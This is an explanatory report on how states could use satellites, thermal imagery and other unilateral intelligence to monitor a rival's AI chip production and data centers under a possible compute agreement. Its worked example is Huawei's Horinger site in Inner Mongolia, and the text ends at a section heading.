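# National technical means for monitoring rival chip fabs and AI data centers

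## What are national technical means, and what would they have to check in a compute agreement?

National technical means are a state's own technical systems for checking whether another state is keeping a treaty. They are mainly satellites, supported by listening posts, ships and aircraft. A state can use them without getting permission from the state it is watching or sending anyone onto that state's territory. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on such systems to verify their 1972 nuclear arms control agreements. Researchers have since asked whether the same systems could verify compliance with limits on artificial intelligence, because training the most capable AI models takes huge numbers of specialized processors, housed in big buildings that use a lot of electricity.

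A compute agreement would limit AI chips, data centers or large training runs, or require its parties to declare them. An AI chip is a processor specialized for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend series. A training run is the long computation that produces a model. No such agreement exists. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to alert each other to serious incidents, but had set no limits on chips, data centers or training.

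After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the US announced an AI dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The dialogue covers methods of testing models but doesn't commit either country to slowing development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Xi and Donald Trump agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how that will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs the main unresolved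 issue.

### A phrase that the treaties left undefined

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on May 26, 1972, known together as SALT I. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted missile defenses, and the *Interim Agreement* restricted launchers for offensive missiles. Article XII of the first and Article V of the second use the same sentence to oblige each party to use the "national technical means of verification at its disposal" in keeping with international law. Both articles also forbid interference with those means, but neither defines them.

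Secrecy was one reason. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* calls the phrase a euphemism for each country's technical intelligence systems, chiefly the satellites that both countries had flown for over a decade and neither discussed in public. In June 1972 the US defense secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to admit that the satellites existed, so that Congress would believe the government could catch cheating without inspectors on the ground. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, refused, as Richelson (2007) documents in *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance*. A chronology by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had a passage about the safety of US satellites removed from the letter that sent the agreements to Congress. Jimmy Carter acknowledged the photographic satellites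 on October 1, 1978, when the next agreement needed public support.

The other reason was a disagreement about scope. According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, American negotiators usually explained that Moscow would not recognize US intelligence activities in third countries as legitimate, and Washington would not accept a definition that excluded them. In SIPRI's account, vagueness also spared both sides a long quarrel over arbitrary limits and left room for new technology. A 1972 list would have described satellites that dropped capsules of film to Earth, but within a few years the United States was flying satellites that transmitted their pictures by radio.

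The word "technical" has always excluded human intelligence, meaning information from recruited agents, defectors and whistleblowers. Official American usage later narrowed further. The Federation of American Scientists reported that in 2019 the Pentagon dropped the abbreviation from its dictionary, and that an Army manual treated the old term as a name for space-based sensors.

Unilateral monitoring includes national technical means as well as human sources, cyber collection, trade data and open sources, all used without the rival's consent. The distinction matters legally because jamming a satellite would have broken Article XII of the ABM Treaty, while arresting a spy would not. FAS's *Article IV* recounts that some governments objected even to national technical means during the nuclear test-ban treaty negotiations, arguing that states with better ones would use them in a discriminatory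 way. The final text still allowed them.

The arrangement was workable in 1972 because the objects being limited were large, fixed and outdoors. The ABM Treaty, for example, allowed no more than 100 launchers within 150 kilometers of the national capital, and radar complexes no more than three kilometers across. As early as 1968, US analysts stated flatly that the Soviet Union had built no new complexes for intercontinental missiles in the past year, because satellite photographs would have revealed them. An AI chip, by contrast, fits in one hand and is used indoors.

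### From wafer to cluster

AI chips are made on wafers, discs of silicon 30 centimeters across. In a chip factory, or fab, machines build up circuits on each wafer layer by layer over months, forming a grid of identical rectangles called dies. The processor die of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, covers about 814 square millimeters, so only about 60 fit on a wafer. Defects spoil some of those. Manufacturers closely guard their yield, the share of dies that work.

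A processor die alone is of little use for AI because it needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver. High-bandwidth memory solves this by stacking memory dies and placing the stack right beside the processor. Very few firms make this memory at scale. The leaders are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring to make a finished AI chip.

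A country cannot finish more AI chips in a year than the scarcest step in production allows, whether that step is processor dies, memory or packaging. An outside observer can therefore estimate any one of these to get an upper limit on the total.

Manufacturers then mount the finished chips in servers, commonly eight to a server. A data center holds rows of servers, along with the transformers, cooling equipment and backup generators that keep them running. Thousands of chips linked to work on one problem are called a cluster.

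Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. They divide a chip's peak speed by the H100's, which is about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches roughly 780 trillion, so 100,000 of them equal about 79,000 H100-equivalents. The unit is convenient but crude, since it ignores memory. The H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under license in November 2026, counts as one H100-equivalent because it does arithmetic no faster than the H100, but its much larger memory lets it run many large models faster.

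### Four quantities, in rising order of difficulty

A monitor of a compute agreement might have to establish how many chips a rival makes each year, how many it has in total, where they are, and what they are used for.

Yearly production is the easiest of these to check, because so few places can make the chips. An advanced fab costs billions of dollars, takes years to build and cannot move. But an outsider does not know the fab's yield or its product mix. The same production line can make phone processors one month and AI chips the next.

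The total stock of chips is harder to estimate. It equals all past production plus legal and smuggled imports, minus the chips that have failed or left the country, so errors in the yearly figures carry over into the total. If those errors come from a single wrong guess about yield, they all go in the same direction and do not cancel out.

Locating all of a rival's chips is harder still, because it depends on an estimate of the total stock. Suppose a monitor estimates that stock at one million H100-equivalents, give or take 20 percent, and has found sites that hold 850,000. The remainder could be anything from zero to 350,000, so the monitor cannot tell from these numbers whether a hidden cluster exists. The 850,000 figure is also an estimate, since a finished building may be half empty. Spotting one giant data center is easier than calculating a fab's output, but it is hard to be sure there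 are no others.

Use is the hardest thing to check. An operator can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and the building looks the same from above either way. Arms controllers met a similar problem in 1969, when American officials were considering a ban on testing missiles that release several warheads. US spy satellites also released film capsules that fell back to Earth. According to The Space Review, Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO considered what an observer could measure, including the time and place of release, weight, drag and propulsion, and concluded that none of these was distinctive enough to support a verifiable ban. Data centers are even harder to monitor, since an operator can switch from permitted to forbidden work without moving anything.

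A small part of a large declared data center might be enough for a forbidden training run. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the training of the most powerful systems of that year at about 10^25 operations. If an H100 chip sustains a third of its peak speed, reaching a limit set at that level would take about 350,000 chip-days, or 3,500 chips running for 100 days. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a site's computation from its electricity use, but concede that coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

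### Finding, measuring, attributing

To check the four quantities, a monitor has to find a site, measure it and attribute it to someone.

American satellites already split the first two jobs in the 1960s. CORONA photographed huge areas at low resolution to locate targets, and GAMBIT took sharp pictures of a few of them, which analysts could use to work out such things as a missile's range. Finding targets can be the expensive part. The NRO calculated that, in the worst case, searching built-up areas for mobile missile defenses twice every six months would require six launches a year of its new search satellite instead of four, at an extra cost of $96 million. Its officers also worried that the negotiators expected too much, and one wrote of the need to "temper the optimism" about what the satellites could do.

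Ownership was rarely in question during the Cold War, because a silo on Soviet soil belonged to the Soviet state. A data center may have one owner, another operator and a dozen tenants from different countries. In November 2026, AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power. A photograph can show that a data center exists and roughly how large it is, but identifying its customers requires information from contracts. An agreement that counted only the chips on each party's own territory would miss computing power rented abroad.

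### Two proposals for doing it without consent

Wasil and colleagues gave an early list of ten methods for detecting two violations of an AI agreement, unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training. Three of the methods require inspectors on site, and two depend on special features in the chips. A state could use the other five on its own, and the paper calls these "national technical means". This definition is broader than the one in the treaties because it includes whistleblowers, customs records and bank data.

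| Method | What it would pick up | Evasion the paper lists |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Underground sites; pumping heat into a large body of water |
| Whistleblowers | Insiders' reports of undeclared sites or activity | Secrecy; keeping the organization small |
| Energy monitoring | Power use typical of large clusters | Masking consumption; building inside a power plant |
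| Customs data analysis | Unexplained movements of chips and parts | Making chips at home; using older chips |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Shell companies |

Wasil and colleagues present the list as an initial step, and their evidence consists of precedents from other fields. Some of these precedents apply poorly to AI monitoring. Their model for whistleblowers is a US program that pays and legally protects people who report securities fraud, whereas a Chinese engineer who reported a hidden cluster to Washington would risk prosecution for espionage. Customs data are also becoming less useful. Bessent spoke in November 2026 of a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200 as the country builds up its own chip industry, and chips that never cross a border leave no customs record.

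The paper argues that several imperfect methods together can cover such gaps, with one detecting what another misses. This works only if the methods have different weaknesses. A rival that installed domestic chips at a concealed site at a power plant, with a small and closely watched staff, would weaken four of the five methods at once.

In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, turned the idea into advice to the US government. It was responding to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for the means to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination. In Recommendation 12, IFP urges US intelligence agencies to develop unilateral ways of learning where foreign competitors keep large amounts of computing power and how they use it. The tools it names are signals intelligence (information from intercepted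 communications and electronic emissions), human intelligence, satellite and infrared imagery, and accounting of the chip supply chain.

IFP's first reason is that meters in data centers and secure features in chips can check only the sites that a party has reported, so they are worth little if the other side may have large undeclared data centers. The second is that governments may want a deal before this technology is ready, since barely 50 people worldwide work on it by some optimistic counts. Intelligence agencies would then have to do much of the verification. IFP also wants Washington to use the new dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures jointly. Its Recommendation 12 does not specify how large an unreported data center must be before it matters, and the demands on all of those tools depend on that threshold.

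## What can satellite photographs show about an AI data center?

Private companies now sell satellite pictures of almost any place on Earth that are sharper than those the CORONA satellites took. Researchers outside government have used them to study AI data centers in detail, so satellite photography has a fuller public record than the other tools on IFP's list. These pictures, called electro-optical images, record reflected sunlight as an ordinary camera does. Their usefulness for monitoring depends on resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers, and on revisit time, the interval before a satellite can photograph the same place again.

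Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same ground about every five days at 10 meters per pixel, and the images are free. Companies such as Airbus and Vantor sell images at 30 to 50 centimeters per pixel and will point a satellite at a place on request. Prices run from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026). For buyers without a government's budget, price limits how often they can get new images more than orbits do. *Huawei Horinger*, the research group Epoch AI's running file on a large data center in Inner Mongolia, uses seven high-resolution images and has no timeline entry between June 2025 and March 2026. Clouds also block optical images, so the wait can be longer over rainy regions.

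Governments don't publish how much detail their reconnaissance satellites can capture. These satellites probably take sharper pictures than commercial ones, and agencies can probably use them more often, so the public studies suggest a minimum for what American or Chinese intelligence can see. Sharper pictures would help an analyst count small equipment on a roof, but they would not show what is under the roof.

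### Power in, heat out

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so an AI data center needs heavy equipment to bring power in and carry heat away. Much of this equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. The main building, or data hall, is less distinctive. It is usually the largest structure on the site and has a flat, pale roof like many warehouses, but it is surrounded by machinery rather than trucks and loading bays. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relies on a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation to tell an AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

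| Feature | What it looks like from above | Resolution needed |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing, new buildings | Bare earth, then roads and roofs | 10 meters |
| Data hall | Largest building, flat pale roof | 50 centimeters |
| Substation | Gray lot with transformers and steel frames | 50 centimeters |
| Backup generators | Rows of thin rectangles without fans, close to the hall | 50 centimeters |
| Cooling towers | Blocks topped with a few large fans | 50 centimeters |
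| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes topped with a grid of small fans | 30 centimeters or better to count the fans |

The difference between 50- and 30-centimeter resolution matters because power estimates depend partly on the number of fans. A cooling tower fan can be 5.5 meters across, which is 11 pixels at 50 centimeters and easy to see. A chiller fan about one meter across covers only two pixels at 50 centimeters and three at 30. Each chiller at the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, has 24 of these small fans.

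The features also vary from country to country. Chinese operators often put a substation inside a plain rectangular building, identifiable only by the cables coming out of it, and operators in hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates may also keep theirs indoors. Some data centers get their electricity from a plant many kilometers away, and a substation next door may serve a different customer. Analysts usually learn a site's rough location from news reports or company statements before they examine it, and the Federation of American Scientists doubts that pictures alone would be enough to find one.

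### Pictures against press releases

Satellite photographs are most useful while a data center is being built. Builders clear the site, lay foundations, raise the steel frame, add a roof and walls, install the cooling and electrical equipment, and switch the building on. Most of these stages cover a large area and last for weeks, so a monitor can date them even from occasional images. At Horinger, land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025, about 20 months later. A monitor who spotted the clearing would have had more than a year to watch the site before any chips were running.

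The Federation of American Scientists tested what satellite photographs can show on a data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna Data Centers planned to build 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the previous day showed the outline of the site and a dark line through it. A sharper image from a month later showed that the line was the start of a paved road, which confirmed the announcement.

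On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but satellite photographs do not appear to support this. A picture taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations and bare ground on the eastern side, and workers still seemed to be laying concrete over the base in late May and June. What looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company also delayed the opening from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase. The later date fits both the pictures and the 18 to 30 months that a data center usually takes from concept to opening.

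The study's other case is Colossus, now called Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in an old factory in Memphis, Tennessee. In July 2024 the local utility published a satellite image marking an 8-megawatt substation and a planned 150-megawatt one. A third substation later appeared that was about as big as the planned one, so an analyst could estimate that it would also supply about 150 megawatts. In May 2025 the utility confirmed that xAI had asked for another 150 megawatts there, although the second large substation turned out to supply 142. The estimate was close because the utility had already published the capacity of a similar substation a few hundred meters away. Analysts seldom have such a comparison for sites in Inner Mongolia.

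Pictures also exposed a breach of the rules at Memphis. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs commissioned by opponents showed 35 in spring 2025. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image in October showed 12, within the 15 it was by then allowed to keep. According to the study, a satellite could have caught the original breach as well. That matters for a compute agreement because no rival state would allow such a flight. Turbines are easy to police, however, because they stand outdoors in rows and an analyst can count them.

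### From fans to megawatts

IT power, the electricity that a data center's computers can draw, is the most useful quantity that an analyst can get from a photograph, because it limits how many chips can run there. Substations and generators help, but operators often build them with room to spare or, in the case of generators, with less capacity than the site needs at its peak. Epoch AI therefore starts from the cooling equipment. It collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity follows closely from features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space that the unit takes up. The rest is arithmetic:

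IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness is the ratio of the whole site's power draw to that of its computers. Epoch assumes this ratio peaks at 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and at 1.4 for most others.

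For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model's estimate of cooling capacity is close to the figure implied by a permit document. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model estimates a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The permit gives the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies about 212 megawatts under the industry convention that 3 gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton," or 4.396 kilowatts.

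Based on product specifications, a data center's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice, Epoch's estimates have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of reference values from other sources, and Epoch puts the chance that an estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true capacity at about 80 percent. The estimates match the reference values partly because Epoch adjusted the model to fit them after earlier versions made larger errors. The references also seem to be mostly American sites, where permits and company statements are available. No one has published a similar check against a Chinese building.

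Estimating a data center's power capacity from its cooling equipment can fail badly if an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an error it could notice because the figure was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers are hard to assess because they have no obvious fans outside, yet they can house tens of thousands of Trainium AI chips. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power, but a state that wanted to hide its capacity could use it anyway.

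### Horinger, step by step

The best public example from China is Huawei's site at Horinger. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated the site's computing power from commercial satellite images and public sources. The site has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In the North zone, an image from August 18, 2026 showed three cooling towers and a few small chillers on one roof and no cooling equipment on its neighbor. AI servers typically use more than 10 times as much power as ordinary ones in the same space and need far more cooling, so Cottier and Bye ruled out the North zone. That left two buildings in the South zone and two in the West, all with roofs crowded with cooling equipment.

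They counted and sized the cooling units on those four buildings, and the model gave 286 megawatts of IT power. The estimate so far comes almost entirely from pictures and product data for the cooling equipment.

Next they had to decide which buildings were running. Water vapor above a cooling tower is one sign. Colored "ghosts" around the fans are another, and they appear because a satellite records the different colors of an image a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade is in a slightly different place in each. Epoch's file on the site also notes parked cars and completion notices. It numbers the buildings and counts their power as follows:

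| Building | Main evidence that it is running | IT power counted | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | Fan ghosts, June 2025; vapor, March 2026 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 (South) | Fan ghosts and parked cars, May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 (South) | Fan ghosts, August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 (West) | None yet; local completion notice, September 2026 | 46 MW, expected in late December | 23,000 |

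The four buildings add up to 216 megawatts, well short of 286, because Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76 percent. That is the reported share of racks in use across the whole Horinger New Area, the development zone where the site lies. Photographs can't confirm that rate for Huawei's own halls. A turning fan is evidence that a building is giving off some heat, but an analyst can't tell the fan's speed from a photograph, and the racks inside could be full or half empty.

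Cottier and Bye inferred the types of chips from Epoch's estimates of Huawei's Ascend sales over time, assuming that a chip goes into service four months after its sale. This gives a mixture of Ascend 910Cs and some older 910Bs for the first building, and only 910Cs for the others. The three running buildings would hold about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, with about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip, including its share of the other hardware. Epoch compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, which makes a 910C worth 0.76 of an H100, slightly below the 0.79 that 16-bit arithmetic gives. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents.

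Cottier and Bye checked this result against Huawei's sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would hold about 11 percent of them. This suggests that Huawei had enough chips to fill the buildings, but not that it sent them there. Some of the chips in Building 5 could also be Ascend 950PRs, a newer model that Huawei began mass-producing in the first quarter of 2026. The 950PR does less 8-bit arithmetic than the 910C, so the true total would then be lower, but the roof would probably look the same.

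Cottier and Bye's central estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Much of that width probably comes from the cooling step, where Epoch's uncertainty factor of 1.4 alone gives an 80 percent range of 58,000 to 113,000. The assumption about how many racks are installed adds to it, since full halls would mean about 107,000 H100-equivalents and half-empty ones about 53,000. The total also depends heavily on Building 5, which accounts for half of it. Epoch judged from the building's finished exterior and the fan ghosts in one August image that it was running. If it was running only a test load that day, the site's total would be closer to 41,000.

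This is much less precise than the 20 percent error assumed earlier for a national stock. Errors at individual sites would partly cancel in a national total if they were independent. But a wrong assumption about the power draw of Ascend chips, or about how long Huawei takes to install them, would skew the estimates for every Huawei site in the same direction.

### The same megawatt in two countries

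The largest AI data center in the world is Colossus 2, also in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at about 7 percent of its computing power. Part of the gap is a matter of size and part is a matter of what each megawatt contains. Dividing Epoch's estimate of computing power by its estimate of IT power gives the following:

| Site | Main chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
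|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, August 2026 | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | about 480 |
| Colossus 1, February 2025 | Nvidia H100 and H200 | 278 MW | 200,000 | about 720 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | about 1,180 |

A megawatt at Colossus 2 holds about two and a half times as much computing power as a megawatt at Horinger. Nvidia's B200 takes about 2.2 kilowatts of IT power, 50% more than an Ascend 910C, but does more than three times the work. Huawei can't use the most advanced manufacturing processes, so it makes up for weaker chips by installing more of them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, which drew on the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in 2025 that Nvidia's GB200 system delivered 2.3 times as much performance per watt as Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910Cs.

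Identical cooling equipment would therefore point to very different amounts of computing power in the two countries. If the three running buildings at Horinger held Nvidia's B200s and drew the same 170 megawatts, they would contain about 200,000 H100-equivalents, far above the top of the 90 percent interval. The assumption that Horinger uses Huawei chips is fairly safe, because Huawei makes its own and has every reason to use them. It would be much less safe for a Chinese cloud company that buys both Huawei and Nvidia chips, some of them through smugglers.

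The conversion from megawatts to computing power also changes with each generation of chips, and it sometimes falls. According to Epoch AI's review of Huawei's plans, Nvidia says its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the generation that includes the B200. Epoch projects that Huawei's next building at Horinger, expected to open in early 2028 with Ascend 950DT chips, would add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about 270 per megawatt. The 950DT does only about half the 8-bit arithmetic of an H100, although it has more memory. An agreement that limited data centers by megawatts would therefore restrict the two countries unequally, and the inequality would change whenever either introduced a new chip.

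Colossus 2 has kept growing since June. By late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had reached 1,246 megawatts and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has about seven times Horinger's IT power and about 18 times its computing power.

Colossus 2 has a company filing that satellite estimates can be checked against, but Horinger does not. SpaceX's S-1, the disclosure that US law requires before a company offers shares to the public, gives processor counts and megawatts for each phase of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes its chip numbers from the filing and uses images mainly as a check. In September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers at the site, which could support about 200 megawatts. The filing puts the first phase at about 110,000 processors and 210 megawatts. For June 2026, Epoch AI estimated about 850 megawatts from the cooling equipment and 900 from the power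 supply, against 946 from the disclosed figures. These close matches are the strongest evidence that the same method gives roughly the right power at Horinger.

Images have also contradicted the company's own publicity. Early in 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. An image published by Epoch showed cooling equipment for only about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The exaggeration here was commercial, but a government trying to deter a rival might also have reason to overstate its data center capacity, and one that had agreed to limit that capacity would have reason to understate it.

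### Chips, numbers and users

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because an analyst can't easily determine from them the type or number of chips or the power they consume. The Federation of American Scientists calls this view conservative. It agrees that optical images can't show processors or anything else indoors, but says they still allow independent checks of construction and visible equipment, as well as broad estimates of capacity.

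The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the reply concedes chip type and defends only a rough estimate of size. Events since 2024 have weakened the doubts about power. The checks at Omaha and Colossus 2 show that analysts who identify the cooling equipment correctly can estimate a site's capacity to within a few tens of percent. Actual consumption at a given moment is harder to estimate, though thermal images may help. Heim and Pilz were largely right about the type and number of chips. Cottier and Bye worked out both at Horinger from sales data, without which the same 170 megawatts could correspond to anywhere from 81,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents.

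The study suggests that an image of the foundations, taken before the roof goes on, may show the planned rows of racks and so give a rough count of servers. Neither of its case studies uses this method. It would require an image from the right few weeks of construction, and the owner could install different racks later.

Even when Epoch AI has analyzed a data center well, it sometimes doesn't know who uses it or what share they use. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the Colossus 1 data center looked much the same in June 2026 as it had in February, apart from some new solar panels. Yet in May, the AI company Anthropic had signed an agreement to use all of the site's computing capacity, which analysts learned from Anthropic's announcement.

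## What do a data center's heat and electricity use give away?

An analyst can estimate from a building's rooftop cooling equipment how much heat it could remove, but not how much it is removing today. For its Horinger estimate, Epoch AI had to rely on a reported regional average of 76 percent of racks in use. Heat and electricity use are better indicators of current activity because both rise and fall with the work the computers do. In practice, an analyst can usually tell from heat whether a site is running, but finding out how hard it is running requires readings from an electricity meter that the rival owns.

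### Where a hundred megawatts goes

A data center that draws 100 megawatts gives off practically 100 megawatts of heat, because computing stores no energy and the fans, pumps and power supplies turn their share into heat too.

Most of that heat leaves in moving air or in water vapor. Removing 100 megawatts with fans alone takes about 10 tonnes of air per second if the air warms by 10 degrees Celsius. Cooling towers that remove the same heat by evaporation turn about 40 liters of water into vapor per second. A small remainder leaves as infrared radiation from roofs, fan housings, pipes and transformers. Thermal infrared imagery captures only this radiation.

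Suppose the 100-megawatt site covers 5 hectares, or 50,000 square meters. It then rejects 2,000 watts per square meter. Now suppose its whole surface is 10 degrees warmer than the ground around it, at 25 degrees instead of 15. The extra radiation follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law, in which temperatures are in kelvins and 0.96 is the emissivity, a measure of how well a typical roofing material radiates:

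0.96 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × (298⁴ − 288⁴) ≈ 55 watts per square meter

That is less than 3 percent of the heat the site rejects, and the share varies. An operator who runs more fans gets cooler exhaust and cooler surfaces from the same computers. Evaporation carries off a lot of heat with little rise in temperature, so a site with cooling towers can look cooler than one of equal power with air-cooled chillers. To turn a temperature into megawatts, an analyst would also need to know how much air or water was flowing past the warm surface, which a satellite doesn't measure. Sunlight can also deliver up to about 1,000 watts per square meter at midday and make the dark roof of an empty warehouse much hotter than the roof of a busy data hall.

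Heat released into the sea is even harder to detect. Wasil and colleagues listed pumping heat into a large body of water as a way to evade detection, and Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimated the warming from a cluster of sealed capsules on the seabed. They assumed 200 megawatts of heat, a cluster 100 meters wide, and mixing through the top 10 meters of water. A current of 0.17 meters per second would limit the warming to 0.3 degrees, which is within natural variation, and coastal currents are usually faster. In near-still water, 150 megawatts could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4 degrees, so the heat would be easier to detect in a lake or sheltered inlet. Satellites have tracked warm water up to 100 kilometers from a South Korean nuclear plant, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 megawatts and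 discharges at a single point on the surface.

### Warm ground around data centers

Researchers led by Andrea Marinoni at the University of Cambridge used satellite data to estimate that data centers warm the land around them by 2 degrees on average and by as much as 9, but this estimate is disputed. If it were right, a monitor could search for data centers by looking for warm patches in free satellite images.

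In *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, Judge (2026) doubted that the computers caused the warming. The temperature data had a resolution of 500 meters, and most of the 8,472 sites were small, at around 10 to 20 megawatts. Even if all the heat from a 20-megawatt site stayed within one pixel, it would add only 80 watts per square meter, and most of it blows away in a plume. Judge argued that concrete roofs and car parks were enough to explain the warming.

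Harper (2026) reports in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* that a team led by Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation tested the idea against 13 years of thermal satellite images. The team compared 12 data centers built near Tokyo between 2011 and 2025 with control sites. After a data center opened, its site was 1.8 to 2.2 degrees cooler by day because the modern roof reflected more sunlight than the fields it replaced. At night, when server heat should be easiest to detect, the change directly over the buildings was negligible. In dry and continental climates the team found night warming, but it began during construction, before any servers were running, and matched the warming around ordinary warehouses. The team also calculated that warming on the scale claimed earlier would take 6 to 43 times more heat than the data centers can release.

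This makes undeclared data centers harder to find by their warmth, and in a coarse daytime image a working one could even appear as a cool patch. But the Tokyo result concerns ground temperatures averaged over wide areas, and a sharper sensor can pick out a chiller, which is small and hot.

### From 100 meters to 3.5

| Sensor | Width of one pixel | Pixels on a 5-hectare site | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
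| Landsat satellites | 100 m | 5 | Too coarse to separate roof from equipment |
| HotSat-2 satellite | 3.5 m | about 4,100 | One satellite, small scenes |
| Drone or aircraft | Centimeters | Millions | Needs access to the airspace |

Each thermal pixel from Landsat, an American government program whose images are free, covers one hectare. If a bank of chillers covers 500 square meters and is 20 degrees warmer than the rest of that hectare, it raises the pixel's average by about 1 degree. A change in roofing material could also cause a rise of that size. In a thermal image with 3.5-meter pixels, the same chillers fill about 40 pixels of their own.

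The sharper images come from SatVu, a British company. Its first satellite, HotSat-1, was a small spacecraft launched in June 2023 with a mid-wave infrared camera (European Space Agency). It failed about six months later. HotSat-2 followed in March 2026 (Payload, *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*, 2026) and began commercial operations in June (SatNews, *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite*, 2026). SatVu plans to have ten satellites by the end of 2029, which together could photograph a site up to 20 times a day.

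For now the system suits checks on known sites. One scene covers 16 square kilometers, according to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), so covering Inner Mongolia once would take about 74,000 scenes. Clouds also block thermal infrared, although SatVu advertises monitoring "regardless of weather". *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (2026) explains that cloud droplets absorb radiation from the ground and emit their own at a lower temperature, so the sensor records the top of the cloud. Thin cloud is harder to notice because it lowers the reading without making the pixel look obviously wrong. On cloudy days, synthetic aperture radar satellites, which can make images through cloud and in darkness, can show a site's shape but not its temperature.

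HotSat-2 measures temperature contrasts better than exact temperatures. It records wavelengths of roughly 3.7 to 5 micrometers, where hot objects stand out strongly. According to Teague and colleagues, measuring the absolute temperature of the sea takes two channels, near 11 and 12 micrometers, whose difference is used to correct for water vapor in the air. The satellites that carry both channels have much coarser resolution. On land, bare metal can look colder than it is because it radiates poorly. Comparing two night images of the same roof in similar weather avoids much of this trouble.

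Governments may have better thermal images. According to The National (2026), the United States probably has powerful thermal satellites whose images it shares only within the Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This is a belief held by outsiders, and Washington has not published the resolution of such satellites.

### Telling whether a site is on

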